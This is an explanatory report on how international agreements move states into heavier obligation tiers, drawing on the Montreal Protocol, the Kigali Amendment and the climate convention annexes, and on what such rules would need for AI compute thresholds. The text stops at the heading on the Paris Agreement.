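# Graduation rules: how international agreements move states to heavier obligations as they develop, and what such a rule would need for AI

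## What is a graduation rule?

Under many international agreements, poorer or less advanced states owe less than rich ones, or receive help that rich ones do not get, so someone has to decide which states belong in which group. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, uses a numerical threshold. Under Article 5, in the text that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the first chemicals under control could delay its obligations by ten years. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has no such threshold and no definition of a developing country. According to its website, members announce for themselves whether they are developed or developing, though other members can challenge a member that uses the provisions for developing countries.

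A tier is a group of states that have the same obligations, or receive the same relief, under an agreement. Graduation is a state's move to a tier with heavier obligations or less relief because it has developed. A graduation rule is the part of an agreement that causes this move. An agreement can have tiers without a graduation rule. The WTO, for example, has a tier for developing members, but each member decides when to leave it.

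### The seven components

Most graduation rules have some of the following components, and few have all of them.

1. The indicator is the quantity that decides a state's tier. The World Bank looks first at income per person when it decides whether a country may borrow from IDA, its fund for the poorest countries.
2. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the tier changes, such as the 0.3 kilograms in the Montreal Protocol.
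3. A persistence test is a requirement that a state stay past the threshold for a set time before it moves. A country leaves the UN's list of least developed countries only after it has met the criteria at two successive reviews, three years apart.
4. Somebody has to decide. When rich countries charge lower tariffs on goods from poor ones, it is the importing country that draws up the list of beneficiaries, as the WTO notes; an exporter cannot claim a place by calling itself developing.
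5. The transition period is the time between the decision to graduate a state and the full effect of its new obligations. A country on its way off the UN list normally has three years.
6. The consequence is what changes for the state. The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics* gives an example from the WTO, where a developed member must cap its subsidies at 5% of the value of production and a developing member at 10%.
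7. Some rules have a way back, or reverse graduation, for a state whose fortunes turn. The World Bank has readmitted several countries to IDA after their incomes fell.

The consequence and the threshold together can produce what economists call a notch, a point where a small rise in the indicator causes a state a large loss. Suppose that countries with income below $1,000 per person receive cheap loans worth $50 per person a year, and countries above that line receive nothing. A country that grows from $990 to $1,010 gains $20 per person and loses $50. Its government would have been better off if income had not grown, or if it had reported no growth. A persistence test prevents one good harvest or a spike in the oil price from pushing a country over the line, but it does not remove the notch. A transition period spreads the loss over several years, which gives the government time to find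 other money.

Both of these cushions delay graduation. A country leaves the UN list about six years after it first meets the criteria, because it must pass two reviews three years apart and then go through a three-year transition. That delay is tolerable for national income, because a poor country is rarely rich three years later, but it would be a serious defect for a quantity that can change tenfold in those three years.

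The fourth component probably matters most in practice. At one extreme, a state's duties change without a vote once it crosses the threshold. At the other, crossing the threshold only starts a process in which a committee reviews the case and a political body votes, while the state lobbies both. Two rules with the same indicator and threshold can therefore produce quite different results. "Automatic" here means the first design, in which nobody has to agree again before the state's duties change.

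### Losing help and gaining duties

Graduation can mean that a state loses help, such as cheap loans, tariff preferences or technical assistance, or that it takes on duties, such as cutting its emissions or admitting inspectors. Developing-country status at the WTO combines the two, since members that have it get both longer deadlines for carrying out agreements and assistance in doing so.

The important difference between withdrawing a benefit and adding a duty is whose cooperation each requires. A lender that wants to graduate a borrower can stop lending, and an importer can restore its ordinary tariff. The country affected may protest, but its consent isn't needed. Treaties, however, bind only the states that accept them, so a state must agree to a heavier duty, either when the time comes or in advance, by joining an agreement that already contains the rule. It then has to perform the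 duty, and someone has to check that it does. So when a development bank graduates its borrowers smoothly, we can infer little about whether a government would accept inspectors because a formula required it.

Governments have reasons to resist either kind. A country that loses a tariff preference has to compete against neighbours that still have it, and one that loses cheap loans must borrow at market rates, often while much of its population is still poor. New duties fall on particular industries, which can organise against them. According to Drishti IAS's *Developing Country Status in WTO* (2019), a page on an Indian exam-preparation site, South Korea kept its developing status at the WTO from 1995 mainly to protect its farmers, at a time when it charged a tariff of more than 500% on imported rice.

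Some states want the higher status anyway. A government can present graduation to its voters as proof of success, and it may hope that investors will see it the same way. A higher tier can also let a state help write the rules. Or a state may have to accept the heavier duties to get something valuable, such as access to markets. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in November 2026 that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, a recent declaration on AI security whose signatories include heads of government and AI leaders. The article does not specify whether the condition would apply to states, companies or both. If it applied to states, and enough large markets adopted it, a government might volunteer for obligations that it would otherwise fight.

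### Lists, criteria and self-declaration

There are three ways of putting states into tiers in the first place.

The simplest way to decide which states carry heavier obligations is a fixed list. An annex to the 1992 climate convention names the industrialised countries, known as Annex I parties, and a country's duties depend on whether it is listed. Nobody can dispute who is on the list, which is an advantage at signing. But the list then stays the same until somebody amends it, however much the countries have changed.

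With a measured criterion, the drafters agree on a test instead of a list of named states, and a state's obligations can then change as its circumstances do. This requires figures that all sides trust. It also requires an indicator that keeps tracking what the drafters cared about, a requirement that is easy to overlook while the two still move together.

Self-declaration is the easiest of the three to agree on because it needs no data and does not infringe on any state's sovereignty. But it leaves the decision to the party with the most to lose from graduating. The WTO's *Developing Members* page, part of a database on its trade facilitation agreement, lists 90 members as developing, including China, Israel and Hong Kong.

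Real agreements are often hybrids. The ozone treaty used a measured criterion, but the 0.3-kilogram test in *Article 5* applied only to a party that was already "a developing country", a phrase the article leaves undefined, and a state could qualify for the delay only until 1 January 1999. A rule described as "criteria-based" may therefore use its criterion for only part of the sorting.

### The AI terms

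An AI model of the kind behind chatbots acquires its abilities in training, when computers run through enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers little by little. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. (Confusingly, engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip and not the size of a job.)

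The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips running together nonstop would need about four months. Each step up in the exponent multiplies the work by ten, so a limit of 10^26 is ten times as high as a limit of 10^25.

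Regulators worry about what a model can do, but *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), gives two reasons to count the operations used to train it. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have some chance of detecting and counting it. The main weakness the review identifies is that developers need less compute to reach the same ability as algorithms improve, so a threshold that nobody revises will let increasingly capable models fall below it. Most of the proposals in the review use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

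A "frontier model" is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, defines it as a foundation model (a broad model on which others can build many applications) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, above which a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" and its developer has extra duties. A developer with efficient methods could build a model that is frontier in the loose sense but stays under either threshold.

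All of these lines sort models and the companies that build them. A graduation rule sorts states, so it also needs a way to link those companies to states. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, did this for research purposes. They counted a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company with its headquarters there had trained a model at or above the Californian line by 30 July 2026, going by outside estimates of training compute. France and Canada were the awkward cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models but fall short of the line on those estimates. This test is a measured criterion, with an indicator, a threshold and a date. It carries no consequence, so neither government had any reason to dispute the figures.

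### Where AI stands now

The one international treaty on AI that its drafters meant to be legally binding has no tiers of this kind. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page describes it as the first internationally binding legal text on the subject. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) calls the treaty's approach "risk-based", which means that precautions depend on the dangers of an AI system and its use, not on how advanced a country's AI industry is.

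Parties can choose only how they will deal with private companies. In declarations reproduced on the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page, the EU and Norway undertake to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine says it will take other appropriate measures. This is a kind of self-declaration, but it doesn't depend on capability. The United States and San Marino, which have both signed, have the same choice.

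"Binding" also needs a qualification, because the convention does not yet bind anyone. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark global AI treaty* reports that it takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database, whose latest entry dates from June 2026, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so all three required member-state ratifications are still missing. China has not signed, which matters a good deal because, as Schwab and colleagues observe, developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable models.

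Several proposals would set stricter limits on frontier AI, but they remain proposals. The compute thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread, so their proponents are far from agreeing on which models a treaty should cover. Governments have moved more slowly than the drafters. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Reports differ on how much he asked for. In the UN News Service report that allAfrica carried, he asked member states to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) both report a much more demanding request, to develop the framework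 within a year.

allAfrica's outline includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country put these into practice. A day later, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Nothing in these reports suggests heavier duties for some states than for others. But Guterres has also proposed a global fund to build up countries' AI capacity, and participants in Barbados wanted shared regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Because such money and chips are scarce, somebody would eventually have to decide which countries no longer need them.

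## Did the Montreal Protocol's consumption threshold move countries between groups?

The threshold moved countries between groups in the 1990s, mostly into the group with lighter duties. Since 1999, countries have left that group only at their own request. The only attempt by a government to have another country moved, in 2023, ended without a decision.

### What Article 5 required

The 0.3-kilogram test in Article 5(1) applied to a country's yearly consumption of the CFCs and halons listed in Annex A. CFCs were used to cool refrigerators and propel aerosols, and halons were used to put out fires. According to the consolidated treaty text in PacLII's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a developing country qualified for the ten-year delay if its consumption was below the threshold when the treaty entered into force for it, or at any time after that until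 1 January 1999.

"Consumption" here means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by its power to destroy ozone. If a halon does three times as much damage as the reference chemical, ten tonnes of it count as 30 tonnes.

A country of 50 million people therefore had a ceiling of 15,000 weighted tonnes a year (50 million × 0.3 kg). It qualified for the delay if it consumed 14,500 tonnes (0.29 kg per person), but not if it consumed 15,500 (0.31 kg). Suppose it had used 12,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, the base year for countries outside Article 5. Without the delay, it could use only 3,000 tonnes a year from 1994, and none from 1996 except for uses that the parties agreed were essential. The delay gave it until 2010. The gap was fourteen years rather than ten because the parties later moved the developed countries' deadline from 2000 to 1996, while developing countries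 still counted their ten years from the 1990 schedule.

Crossing the threshold also changed who paid. Countries outside Article 5 finance the Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990. The Fund covers the extra costs that Article 5 parties incur in complying, according to the *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023) from IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. So 1,000 tonnes of consumption could turn a country from a grant recipient into a contributor and leave it fourteen fewer years to comply.

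Because the threshold was per person, a populous country could consume a large total amount and stay below it. China had about 1.2 billion people in the mid-1990s, so its ceiling was about 360,000 tonnes, 24 times that of the country in the example. It could have become the world's largest user of these chemicals without coming near the threshold.

Low consumption at any time before 1999 was enough for a country to qualify under Article 5(1), which has no clause for removing a country later. The article's second paragraph barred Article 5 parties from consuming more than 0.3 kilograms per person, but did not specify what would happen if one did.

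At their annual meeting in 1992, the parties decided how to treat an Article 5 party that exceeded the consumption limit. Under *Decision IV/15*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, they would consider each case individually, when the country itself asked them to. A committee would then look for "an amicable solution", which might include a schedule of reductions and technical and financial help. An Article 5 party that exceeded the limit therefore kept its status and could expect a negotiation, possibly with more aid.

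### How the parties used the test in the 1990s

A year later, in *Decision V/4*, the parties noted that Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did not operate under Article 5 because each consumed more than the threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person. The parties still regarded all six as developing countries, but the six had to follow the developed countries' schedule. At the same meeting, the parties moved Malta and Bahrain into Article 5, with effect from 1991, because their consumption was below the threshold. They also promised to reclassify the other six countries if new data justified it.

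The test required reliable consumption figures, though, and many governments had none. In 1994 the parties adopted *Decision VI/5*, which had the Secretariat classify developing countries with incomplete data temporarily, using whatever information it had. A temporary place in Article 5 lasted two years from the decision, and a country that had not reported by then would lose it. A country could get up to two more years if it had asked the Fund's Executive Committee and the treaty's Implementation Committee for help. Countries already getting help had a tighter deadline. Once the Executive Committee had approved a country's programme and the strengthening of its institutions, the country had one year to report its base-year data. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its status unless a Meeting of the Parties decided otherwise.

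This was a sensible way to assign the burden of proof. A government close to the threshold might otherwise have gained by reporting nothing, but under the parties' rule it would lose the later deadlines and any new Fund projects. To protect work in progress, the Fund would keep paying for projects it had approved during the temporary period, even if the data later put the country outside Article 5.

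It is less clear how often countries lost their status for failing to report data. The Secretariat's index of classification decisions, *Definitions and classification*, lists no decision with a title about such a loss, but a loss under the rule needed no separate decision. Judging by the titles in the Ozone Secretariat's list of 2003 decisions, the parties were still dealing that year with temporarily classified countries that had not reported their data. Some of these may have been new parties, but countries evidently remained in the category despite the two-year limit.

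Decision VI/5 also stopped countries from changing their status by revising old figures. A country could correct its data for a past year, but its classification for that year would stand. This rule affected Brunei in 1997. Its revised figures for 1994 and its figures for 1995 both put it under the threshold, but in *Decision IX/33* the parties admitted it to Article 5 only from 1 January 1995, based on the 1995 data alone. The rule delayed Brunei's admission by one year, which seems a minor drawback given that it removes most of the temptation to rewrite past figures.

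Countries that joined Article 5 late ended up between the two groups. Under Decision VI/5, a developing country that started outside Article 5 and later joined it could use what remained of its ten-year delay. The parties would not ask it to pay into the Fund. They also urged it not to request money for its national programme, but did not forbid this. A wealthy state can therefore keep the later deadlines and voluntarily take no grants.

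All six countries that were over the threshold in 1993 appear to have joined the Article 5 group later. Cyprus must have, because it asked to leave the group in 2005. Kuwait represented Article 5 parties on the Fund's Executive Committee in 2024, according to IISD, and the United Arab Emirates is in one of the later groups of Article 5 parties. US regulations reproduced by FindLaw list South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Singapore as developing countries. Because countries qualified through low consumption, one that cut its use of CFCs early could gain extra time to eliminate the rest.

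### Why the test lost its use after 1999

The cut-off date was part of the reason, since from 1 January 1999 a fall in consumption no longer qualified a country for the delay. The larger problem was that the test measured consumption of the Annex A chemicals, which the treaty was meant to eliminate. Every party had to stop consuming CFCs by 2010, so even a country that grew rich after 1999 used less of these chemicals every year, and 0.3 kilograms per person could no longer distinguish a rich country from a poor one. Manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners moved to substitutes, first HCFCs and then HFCs, which the test does not count.

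The remaining condition was being a developing country, and the parties had deliberately set no test for it. In *Decision IV/7* (1992), they noted a working group's recommendation to adopt no criteria for future classification and to consider each country's application individually.

In practice they relied on other organisations. They accepted Moldova in 1997 because the World Bank and the OECD classed it as developing and the UN Development Programme counted it as a net recipient of aid, according to *Decision IX/26*. They accepted Kyrgyzstan in 2000, after the cut-off date, and in *Decision XII/11* they cited its difficult economic situation, its World Bank classification and its low consumption. (The wording of Article 5 leaves room for this. The date limits when a country's consumption must have been low, and says nothing about when the parties may recognise the country as developing.)

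South Africa had already met the developed countries' obligations when it applied for developing status in 1997. It passed the consumption test, having used less than 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined the treaty, and other environmental agreements already treated it as developing. But reclassification alone would have allowed it to resume using chemicals it had given up. The parties accepted its application in *Decision IX/27* after it undertook not to return to those chemicals and not to ask the Fund to pay for commitments that developed countries had made before the parties met. South Africa therefore got lighter duties only for the future. In 2007 the parties had to take a separate decision on its eligibility for funding.

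Five countries have moved from the Article 5 group to the heavier obligations since 1999, all at their own request: Slovenia in 2000, Malta in 2004, Cyprus in 2005, Romania in 2007 and Croatia, which asked in 2013 and took on the heavier obligations from 2014. The decisions on Slovenia (*Decision XII/12*), Malta (*Decision XVI/40*) and Croatia (*Decision XXV/16*) are each a couple of sentences long and contain no figure for consumption or income. All five countries joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013, and EU rules on these chemicals were stricter than the Article 5 schedule, so the change of status probably added little to what EU membership required.

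### The attempt to reclassify China

China had been on the parties' list of developing countries since their first meeting, in 1989. When the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which extends the treaty to HFCs, in September 2022, it required the Secretary of State to propose removing China from that list before the parties' 35th meeting. The United States submitted this proposal as a draft decision for the meeting, which opened in Nairobi on 23 October 2023. According to SilverLining, an American non-profit that followed the talks, reclassification would have brought forward China's deadlines and ended its eligibility for the Fund (*Updates from 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (MOP35)*, 2023). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in the United States, complained in *UN Montreal Protocol meeting begins in Nairobi* that China's status gave it "a relative free pass".

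The parties first disputed whether the subject could be on the agenda, and UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023) records both sides' arguments. China's delegate argued that under Decision IV/7 countries apply for themselves, and that no party had ever tried to change another's status. She called the proposal a violation of state sovereignty and an abuse of procedure. On the merits, she argued that status rested on historical responsibility, and that developing countries, including China, had emitted far less than developed ones, both in total and per person. She added that a few economic indicators were not enough to determine whether a country was developed.

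The American delegate replied that any party may add an agenda item if it does so in time, and that Decision IV/7 called for this kind of case-by-case consideration. He pointed out that earlier meetings had changed countries' classifications. He added that China had become the world's second-largest economy since 1989 and was now the largest producer and consumer of the controlled chemicals.

Most of the countries named in IISD's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023) took China's side. Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau wanted only the state concerned to be able to start a reclassification. The Gambia called the proposal "trivial politicking", and Kuwait wanted a wider set of indicators than economic growth. Bahrain, which had entered Article 5 on its consumption figures, recalled that the parties had always based their decisions on consumption. Australia and Canada supported the United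 States on procedure, which did not commit them to a position on China. Japan went a little further, arguing that the financial arrangements should take account of economic change. Much of the opposition probably came from a concern raised by one delegate, whom UNEP does not name, that many other developing countries could face removal later.

The record partly supports each side. In 1993 the parties placed six developing countries outside Article 5, and nothing in their decision suggests that those countries had asked for it. But the parties acted on consumption data and did not change the six countries' status as developing countries. The United States wanted to change a country's status as a developing country, and the parties had declined to adopt criteria for that status. Another delegate pointed out that Decision IV/7 has a procedure for granting the status but none for withdrawing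 it. Even the parties' informal test would not have helped the United States much, because China was still on the OECD's list of countries eligible for aid.

The parties spent about two hours on the agenda, which usually takes a few minutes. They then agreed to the co-chair's proposal to leave the item in square brackets, with a footnote that its inclusion was "a pending issue" for informal talks. SilverLining describes the proposal as both on and off the agenda. The item was still there at the end of the week, but IISD found that most participants believed "we will not discuss it for a long time".

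They seem to have been right. IISD's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024) does not list reclassification among the matters held over for later meetings, and IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) does not include it among the main disputes. The parties met again in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026 and adopted 22 decisions, including a $695 million budget for the Fund for 2027 to 2029. The Ozone Secretariat's account of that meeting mentions disagreements over atmospheric monitoring and illegal trade, but not China's status. A summary can leave out a procedural quarrel, so somebody may have raised the matter again, but the parties probably did not decide anything.

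### The Kigali groups

By then the parties had already found another way to sort countries for new chemicals. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. It kept the old division between Article 5 parties and the rest, and split each side in two. Each of the four groups has its own baseline, a level of past use from which its cuts are measured (official text in Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2024).

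| Group | First limit on HFC consumption | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% below baseline in 2019 | 85% below in 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 5% below baseline in 2020 | 85% below in 2036 |
| Article 5, Group 1: most developing countries, including China | Freeze at baseline in 2024 | 80% below in 2045 |
| Article 5, Group 2: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Freeze at baseline in 2028 | 85% below in 2047 |

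No income threshold would produce these groups. India and Qatar are both in Group 2, while China, which is richer than India and poorer than Qatar, has to start four years earlier. Countries negotiated the groups, and the Gulf states could argue that very hot countries need more time to find substitute refrigerants for air conditioning.

Fixed dates also caused a problem. Group 1's baseline depends partly on HFC use in 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic had reduced demand in some countries, so those countries got baselines below their normal use. At Nairobi, seven years after negotiators chose the base years, the parties named eight of these countries, including Cuba and Rwanda, and agreed to defer any review of their compliance until data for 2026 are available.

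Still, the dates have brought heavier duties to developing countries without reclassifying them, which the consumption threshold did not do. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Secretariat reports in *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that HFC production and consumption in Article 5 parties began to fall in 2023. China accepted the amendment in 2021 and its freeze began in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). Its next step, a 10% cut, is due in 2029 regardless of its income by then.

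## Why have the climate convention's lists of countries barely changed?

The 1992 climate convention has two lists of countries with heavier duties, and no criterion for putting a country on either. Since 1992 the parties have added six new countries to the longer list, all small and all with their own approval, and have removed Turkey from the shorter one. No country has joined either list because it grew rich or began to emit more. The 2015 Paris Agreement stopped using the lists to decide who must cut emissions, but who has to pay still largely depends on the division between developed and developing countries.

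### What the lists require

Annex I lists the countries that belonged to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in 1992, along with former communist countries in Europe. They agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, aiming to return them to 1990 levels. Being on the list was a small burden until 1997, when the Kyoto Protocol gave Annex I countries individual, binding limits for 2008 to 2012. Together, these limits amounted to a cut of about 5% from 1990 levels. Developing countries had no such limits. Annex II lists only the 1992 OECD members, which must also help developing countries with money and technology.

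The drafters copied a membership list instead of setting criteria, which produced some odd results. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023), a history of these categories, reports that Turkey was on Annex II and so had to help finance Saudi Arabia, which had about twice Turkey's income per person. Singapore, Israel, Qatar and Kuwait were on neither Annex I nor Annex II.

The drafters could have defined the list as "members of the OECD", so that it changed with the organisation's membership. Mexico and South Korea would then have joined the list automatically when they entered the OECD in the 1990s. The European Union wanted all OECD members to take on commitments at Kyoto. Mexico replied that belonging to an organisation had nothing to do with its duties under the convention, and both Mexico and South Korea stayed off the lists.

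### How a country can change lists

Under Article 4.2(f) of the climate convention, the parties had to review both lists of countries by 31 December 1998 and could amend them "with the approval of the Party concerned". The article required no later review. Under Article 4.2(g), a country outside Annex I can notify the UN that it intends to be bound by the emissions commitments, without a vote.

Any party can also propose an amendment to the lists at the annual conference. The parties must try to reach consensus, and if they fail, three-quarters of those present and voting can adopt the change. The UNFCCC secretariat's note *Review of information and possible decisions under Article 4.2(f) of the Convention* (1998) explains that a change to an annex binds every party after six months, except those that object in writing. This procedure, called tacit acceptance, spares the parties a long wait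 for national parliaments. It also means that a country that does not want to graduate can object within the six months, and the change will not bind it even if three-quarters of the parties voted to add it to Annex I.

### The countries that tried to move

The parties used the review once, at Kyoto in 1997. They replaced Czechoslovakia with the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and added Croatia, Slovenia, Liechtenstein and Monaco, all of which had agreed. Nobody objected, and the changes took effect on 13 August 1998. A month later, the UNFCCC reported that no other party had asked to join either list.

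Malta joined Annex I under a 2009 decision, and Cyprus asked to join in 2011. According to IISD, Cyprus wanted the same legal status as the other EU members on the list. As in the ozone regime, both countries changed status after joining the EU.

Turkey wanted to leave the lists rather than join them. The drafters had put it on both Annex I and Annex II because it had been an OECD member since 1961, and it refused to ratify the convention on those terms. In 1997 Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed removing Turkey from both lists. The EU and Australia objected that Turkey should first show it was willing to accept some obligations, and other countries worried about the precedent. In 2001 the parties compromised by removing Turkey from Annex II, keeping it on Annex I, and recognizing its "special circumstances".

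Turkey ratified the convention in 2004 and the Kyoto Protocol in 2009, but it never had a Kyoto emissions limit, because it was not a party to the convention when the others negotiated theirs. It also got international funding to prepare its first report on emissions. So Turkey formally remained in the upper tier but had hardly any of the duties that made the tier burdensome. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* notes that Turkey was still asking to leave Annex I after 2015.

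Kazakhstan volunteered for heavier duties in 2000 through the notification procedure. The parties agreed the next year that it would count as an Annex I party under the Kyoto Protocol once it ratified, but not under the convention itself. It ratified in 2009 but still had no numerical limit, because those limits were in a separate table, the Protocol's Annex B, and changing that table required another amendment. Kazakhstan's proposal for one was on the agenda that UNFCCC (2011) issued for that year's talks, a year before the first Kyoto period ended. The country got a limit for 2013 to 2020 in an amendment that came into force on the last day of 2020.

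Belarus was on Annex I from the start but had no Kyoto limit, again because it had not been a party to the convention in 1997. In 2006 the Kyoto parties agreed to set its limit at 8% below its 1990 emissions. But tacit acceptance did not apply to Annex B, so three-quarters of the parties had to ratify the amendment. Too few did, and it never took effect.

Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, examined these three cases and blamed a combination of onerous procedures, contentious politics and concerns over "environmental integrity". The last concern arose because a country's entry into the upper tier could increase total emissions. Emissions in the former Soviet countries collapsed along with their economies after 1990, and a country with a Kyoto limit could sell the allowances it didn't need. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and 60 million now. A limit 8% below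 1990 would give it 92 million tonnes of allowances, 32 million more than it needed, and if it sold them, the buyers could emit more. Negotiators called this surplus "hot air", and it gave other parties a good reason to hesitate. Depledge nevertheless argued for an easier procedure for amending Annex B, to bring in new participants.

### Russia's proposal for a periodic review

In May 2011 Russia proposed adding a sentence to Article 4.2(f) that would have required the parties to review both lists periodically until they had achieved the convention's objective. In its letter, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Proposal from the Russian Federation to amend article 4, paragraph 2 (f)* (2011), Russia argued that the lists should reflect economic and technological changes since 1992. The proposal was modest, since it set no threshold and would have kept the article's requirement for the approval of the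 party concerned.

At that year's conference in Durban, Russia declared that the parties had exhausted the search for consensus and asked for a vote. Chee's *Deep divide over Russian proposal to amend UNFCCC Article 4.2(f)*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to developing countries, reports the argument that followed. China denied that all efforts were exhausted, and India argued that the conference would have to decide by consensus whether they were. If India was right, the convention's provision for a three-quarters majority vote is nearly useless, because a minority blocking consensus can also refuse to agree that consensus has failed.

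The parties took up the proposal again in 2012. According to Chee's *Deep divide over Russia's proposal to amend Convention*, China argued that the parties could already add and remove countries, and Turkey replied that an efficient procedure would have let it leave Annex II much earlier. Canada pointed out that nothing in the proposal would compel any country to change lists. By 2014 China wanted to drop the subject, according to Chiew and Chee's *COP* (2014). The UNFCCC's *COP30 agenda as adopted*, from November 2025, still listed the item as "held in abeyance".

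### Was it the procedure, the blocs or the principle?

The voting rules explain why Russia's proposal failed, and the ratification rule for Annex B explains what happened to Belarus, but neither explains why so few countries applied. The parties accepted the small European states with little trouble, and Kazakhstan's notification required no vote. Countries such as Singapore and Qatar could have used either route and didn't. After Kyoto, joining Annex I meant accepting the prospect of a binding limit in return for very little, so I think the lists have barely changed mainly because of incentives, and less because of the amendment procedure.

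Some political scientists have suspected that the lists themselves hardened the dispute. In *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (2012, final version 2014), Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa proposed that sorting countries into groups in a treaty creates new conflicts on top of their real disagreements. Members of a group share an interest in keeping its privileges, and they may come to see one another as allies. The researchers coded how nine prominent participants responded to one another over two years of climate talks. They found that membership of Annex I affected who agreed with whom, even after accounting for differences in the countries' interests.

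The study's sample was small, with nine participants over two years, and it did not test which of the two mechanisms was at work. In *Institutionalization of a cleavage*, Castro and Kammerer (2021) examined this question using records of agreement and disagreement between pairs of countries from 1995 to 2013. They found that the division owed more to material incentives than to group identity. Developing countries seem to have defended the division mainly because it was worth money to them, so a new treaty with different groups would probably meet the same resistance.

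Developing countries gave a different reason, which was that the lists recorded who had caused the problem. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a country that industrialised in the 1800s has contributed far more to warming than its current emissions suggest. At the 2012 talks, Saudi Arabia's delegate contrasted two decades of economic change with 150 years of emissions. India's delegate added that developing countries had by then pledged larger cuts than developed ones. China, India and their allies also held that most rich countries had failed to cut their own emissions as promised or to provide the support they owed, and were now trying to pass the work on to others (Ott, Obergassel and colleagues, 2014, in *Climate policy*).

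Historical responsibility is a good argument against using present income as the only indicator. It is a weaker defence of the actual lists, which followed OECD membership. Turkey was on both lists although its emissions were a small fraction of the Annex I average. Historical responsibility also changes, since a country that emits heavily for several decades builds up a history of its own. A rule based on it would need a slow-moving indicator, such as total past emissions per person, and a review every decade or so.

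### Formulas that governments never adopted

In the 2000s Michel den Elzen, Niklas Höhne and others developed a fairly detailed graduation rule for the climate, called the multi-stage approach. A country starts with no numerical commitment, then has to slow the growth of its emissions, and finally has to cut them. It changes stage when it crosses a threshold. Some versions use an index that adds income per person, in thousands of dollars, to emissions per person, in tonnes.

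Suppose the second stage starts at a score of 5 and the third at 12. A country with an income of $6,000 and emissions of 4 tonnes per person scores 10, so it is in the second stage. If its income grows by 6% a year and its emissions by 3%, it passes 12 in the fourth year and has to start cutting. If it holds its emissions at 4 tonnes instead, it passes 12 in the fifth year. Restraint delays the cuts by only a year because income accounts for most of the rise in the score. The relative weight of income and emissions depends on the units used, and there is no natural way to convert dollars into tonnes.

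*Graduation and Deepening* (Axel Michaelowa, Butzengeiger and Jung, 2005) combined an index of this kind with a bargain. The plan would group developing countries by their emissions and income per person, and those in the higher groups would take on stricter targets. In exchange, industrialised countries would deepen their own cuts to an average of 23% below 1990 levels in 2013 to 2017, according to the summary in the Centre for Science and Environment's *Graduation and deepening*. The plan would also have eliminated the existing "hot air" (surplus emission allowances), so that newcomers could not demand the same concession as a condition of joining.

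Both schemes needed the consent of the countries they would have moved. Each government could also calculate roughly when its country would be moved, and a large, fast-growing country had a strong reason to refuse. In 2014 Brazil proposed a softer version, "concentric differentiation", which put the Annex I countries in the centre, with absolute cuts, and the others in outer circles, with lighter types of target. Governments did not adopt that either.

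### What Paris changed

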